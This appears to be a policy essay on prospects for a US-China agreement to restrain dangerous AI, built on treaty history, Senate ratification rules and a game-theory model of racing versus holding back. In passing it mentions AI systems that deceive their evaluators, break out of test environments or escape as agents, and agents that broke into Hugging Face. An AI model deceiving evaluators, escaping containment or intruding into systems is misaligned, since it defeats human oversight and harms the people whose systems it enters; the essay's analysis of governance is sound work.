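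In the United States, a treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The Senate has approved arms control treaties under this rule, including the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which passed by 93 votes to 5. But in 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, with 48 votes for and 51 against. China has signed that treaty but not ratified it, and many analysts think it is waiting for the United States to ratify it first.

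A president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can easily drop it, as Trump dropped the Iran deal. Chinese negotiators have no reason to concede much in return for a promise that may last one term. Treaties are only somewhat safer, since presidents have also withdrawn from several of them.

Both governments also have economic reasons for caution. Trump said after Shenzhen that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But in polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found similar results. It is uncertain how many of them would change their vote over the issue. Xi faces no hostile senate, but China's latest five-year plan gives AI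 a central place, and he would have to explain any limit to the officials and companies carrying out the plan.

### Do they fear the same thing?

The 2024 talks in Geneva went badly partly because the two delegations came to discuss different subjects. The United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

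Their lists of dangers have since become more alike. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that the latest version of China's AI safety framework names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is only guidance. Governments that name the same dangers can also disagree about how likely they are, and one that puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand will behave very differently from one that puts it at one in ten.

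Experts disagree too much about the danger of AI to settle the question for the United States and China. In surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave it a lower chance. Politicians who want to race to develop AI can therefore find respectable scientists who agree with them.

### A game with two answers

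Suppose each country can either hold back from a dangerous kind of AI or race to build it. Holding back together is worth 50 to each. A country that races alone wins 100, but there is a chance *q* that it causes a disaster costing 1,000. Racing alone is then worth, on average,

100 − 1,000*q*

which is less than 50 once *q* exceeds 5%.

Under the game's other assumptions, both countries lose 1,000 in a disaster, whoever causes it. A country that holds back while its rival races wins nothing. If both race, the chance of disaster is still *q*, and each gets 30 before subtracting any loss from disaster, because they share the prize and duplicate the expense.

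| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Value to the country if *q* is 2% | Value if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Hold back | 80 | 0 |
| Hold back | Race | −20 | −100 |
| Race | Race | 10 | −70 |

When *q* is 2%, each country does better by racing whether or not its rival races, so both race and end up with 10 instead of 50. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that safety standards can create between companies, and promises alone cannot solve it.

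When *q* is 10%, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it still prefers to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries want the same outcome, but neither will choose it without enough confidence in the other. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

*p* > 30 ÷ (1,000*q* − 20)

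A country needs to be only about 38% sure of its rival if *q* is 10%, but 75% sure if *q* is 6%. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and a government needs less trust if it fears disaster more.

Differing beliefs can still lead both countries to race. If American leaders think *q* is 2% and Chinese leaders think it is 10%, the United States will race whatever China does. China can foresee that, so it races too, although it would have held back if American leaders had also thought *q* was 10%. Even two frightened governments may race if neither knows how frightened the other is.

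The numbers are only illustrative. If winning were worth 500, racing alone would stay attractive until *q* reached 45%. If instead the disaster were worth −10,000, racing alone would stop being attractive at 0.5%. Restraint could also be easier than the table suggests. If a second racer added its own risk and nearly doubled the chance of disaster, then at a *q* of 10% joining a race would be worth about −160 and staying out −100, so a country would hold back even if its rival raced.

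In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that the United States and China face an assurance game, but they argue for it differently. Advocates of an American race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China might attack an American project, and losing control of the system would threaten the United States itself. The assumption that motivates the race therefore also makes it dangerous. This is a good argument against people who make that assumption, but it is less relevant to most officials, who want a general lead in technology. The paper's claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI also looks doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public.

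Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two unequal countries and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys about AI in general. They find that a race is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other gambles on overtaking it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, similarly find that a capable and hostile follower may cut corners. Roussel and colleagues see growing alarm about AI as a reason for hope, though they concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

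### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader in AI could persuade a laggard to give up the most dangerous research by sharing some of its discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this exchange in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper. They find that a laggard that is far enough behind will sometimes accept the deal or simply give up, which they call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. But if ordinary AI is profitable enough, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, and a leader with a huge lead has little reason to share.

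A deal may then be possible only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. In one worked example, both sides would cooperate when the laggard was two discoveries behind. When it was one behind, the laggard preferred to race, and when it was three behind, the leader preferred to keep its technology to itself. Sharing technology can also work where paying the laggard would fail. A laggard that takes money falls further behind until the leader can safely stop paying, whereas shared technology keeps it close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

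The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an example of rival powers cooperating. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without nuclear weapons, some of which could have built one within years, objected to being permanently divided from those that had them. The final text of 1968 promised them civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a vast increase in nuclear states within a decade, but there are only nine today.

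The treaty is not the only reason countries have gone without nuclear weapons, since American protection also persuaded some allies to do so. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that help with civilian nuclear technology made countries more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be to sell China better chips if it accepted safety rules. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. The objection is fairly strong, because China could use the chips to train the models the deal was meant to prevent. Sharing safety methods or giving China supervised access to American models over the internet would be less risky, but also less tempting. Any of these deals would still require China to let the United States reach the most powerful AI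 first, which Salib expects it to refuse. The NPT was unequal in a similar way, since it let the superpowers keep their bombs while weaker states went without. For China to join, an AI treaty would have to restrain the United States as well.

### What the Montreal Protocol had going for it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of using trade restrictions to get countries to join a treaty. It limited the chemicals, mainly CFCs, that were destroying the ozone layer, and required its parties to stop importing them from countries that had not joined. Later rules extended the ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a country that stayed out risked losing customers. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help poorer members switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did.

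The protocol also required at least eleven ratifications before it could take effect, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. This meant that no country had to fear being bound while most of its competitors were not.

An AI treaty could instead take effect once the countries that ratify it hold a set share of the world's computing power. Estimates from 2025 gave the United States about 75% of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. A two-thirds threshold would let the treaty start without China. A 90% threshold would require both countries, so either could ratify first without risk, because the treaty wouldn't bind it until the other joined. That would solve part of the trust problem in the assurance game, though each country could still fear that the other would cheat afterwards. It would also let either country block the treaty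 by refusing to ratify. The nuclear test ban treaty has a similar weakness, since it requires ratification by 44 named states and still hasn't taken effect thirty years after it opened for signature.

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none, for reasons that are discouraging for AI. American officials had concluded that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country cut them. Manufacturers could develop and sell substitutes, and no military depended on a lead in CFC technology. The treaty's trade rules mainly brought in countries that were slower to join.

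Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect. When factories in eastern China illegally made a banned CFC after 2012, scientists found the extra gas in the atmosphere and traced much of it to the region, and emissions later fell. Other countries couldn't detect a secret AI training run this way, because it releases no such gas.

Salib proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to push China into a mutual slowdown, but China has shown that it can retaliate. In 2025 it responded to very high American tariffs with controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers needed, and both governments backed down within weeks.

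### Starting without one of them

If the United States and China cannot agree, either could start with its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allies to develop AI, alongside international safeguards that could begin small. The IAEA's first safeguards, for example, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

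The precedents for getting a major power to join a treaty late are mixed. China condemned the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a way for the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the next year and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. When it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it could keep its arsenal, so it gave up little by joining. If China follows the same pattern with AI, it will join once it has caught up, which may be too late for a treaty meant to stop superintelligence.

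Members can also leave when they fear a country that hasn't joined. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning landmines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw because of the Russian threat. An AI coalition that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would face the same pressure to withdraw every time a Chinese model topped a ranking. A coalition without the United States would not cover most of the developers it wanted to control.

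### Two first, then the rest

The history of nuclear arms control favours starting with only the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements despite distrusting each other throughout. They set up a hotline in 1963, drafted the core of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between them, and limited their missiles in 1972. A 1991 treaty made much deeper cuts, allowing each side 6,000 deployed warheads.

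Two conditions that AI lacks helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit nuclear weapons. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and once each could destroy the other, extra warheads added little. Stafford and Trager point out that more AI capability, by contrast, keeps bringing more benefits, and a single breakthrough might bring a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

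Widening a two-country deal also takes concessions. The superpowers had to rewrite the NPT before others would accept it, and they never managed to bring China into nuclear arms control. China refused to join talks in 2020 on the grounds that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. Other countries developing AI could likewise object to an American-Chinese limit on computing power on the grounds that they have far less of it.

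### A shared vocabulary

The United States and China have not even agreed on a name for their dialogue on AI. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary of AI risks. They cannot exchange warnings about "loss of control" if one side means an escaped AI agent and the other means a chatbot that criticises the government.

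As a precedent, China led the five permanent members of the Security Council in producing a glossary of 227 nuclear terms in their languages, published in 2015. The glossary made later conversations easier, but China's arsenal still more than doubled in the following decade. A shared AI vocabulary would not stop a race either. It could still help in a way the table above leaves out, because a country that can describe its fears precisely has a better chance of convincing its rival that they are real.

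The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea set rules for ships and aircraft that came close to each other, and officers met every year to discuss violations. It didn't limit weapons, which helps explain why it survived so many crises. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thinks the United States and China can cooperate on AI without trust or consensus. Joint rules for testing AI agents would be a reasonable place to try.

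### McGuire's limit and Bengio's choice

McGuire thinks the September summit, which produced a dialogue and an incident channel, may already have achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations during Xi's visit, he called a deal "extremely unlikely today" but argued that the United States could take steps to make one likelier. His view of the summit is easy to defend because the channel doesn't require either country to give up any capability, and almost any further step would.

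Bengio told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" but the product of choices, according to Yeni Şafak. He was talking mainly about companies, which he said should not be allowed to claim they are trapped. He is right about companies, because a government can change the rules for all its companies at once. The United States and China have a stronger claim to be trapped, because no authority can change the rules for governments in the same way.

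Still, McGuire is describing what the two governments would accept now, while Bengio is arguing that they could come to want something else. Both views are consistent with the game. Leaders who put *q* at 2% will race even with good inspectors, but if they came to put it at 10%, they could hold back with quite mediocre ones. McGuire's limit could therefore change quickly, most likely because of an accident.

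### Would an accident help?

Frightening events have sometimes led to agreements quickly. The US-Soviet hotline and the atmospheric test ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet for two days, until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. By the end of September, states had adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, and both superpowers signed it.

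COVID-19 had the opposite effect from Chernobyl. The United States and China blamed each other and became less willing to share information. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, whereas everyone knew whose reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, so the Soviet Union could not plausibly accuse anyone else.

An AI accident could easily resemble COVID-19 in this respect, because an escaped agent might be mistaken for a foreign attack. Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", three months after OpenAI had explained how its own agents broke into Hugging Face. He added that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An official who reasons like this would respond to the next accident by trying harder to outpace China.

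Whether an accident leads the two governments to hold back depends on how much it raises their fear and how much it lowers their trust in each other. Suppose both put *q* at 6% and are 60% confident in each other. Holding back requires 75% confidence, so they race. An accident then raises *q* to 10%, which lowers the required confidence to 38%. If they are still 60% confident in each other, they can now hold back. But if mutual accusations cut their confidence to 30%, they keep racing, even though they now think the danger is greater.

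Preparation can make the better outcome more likely. The Chernobyl convention took only five months, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines in January 1985 on reporting such accidents. Negotiators therefore had a text to work from when governments suddenly wanted one.
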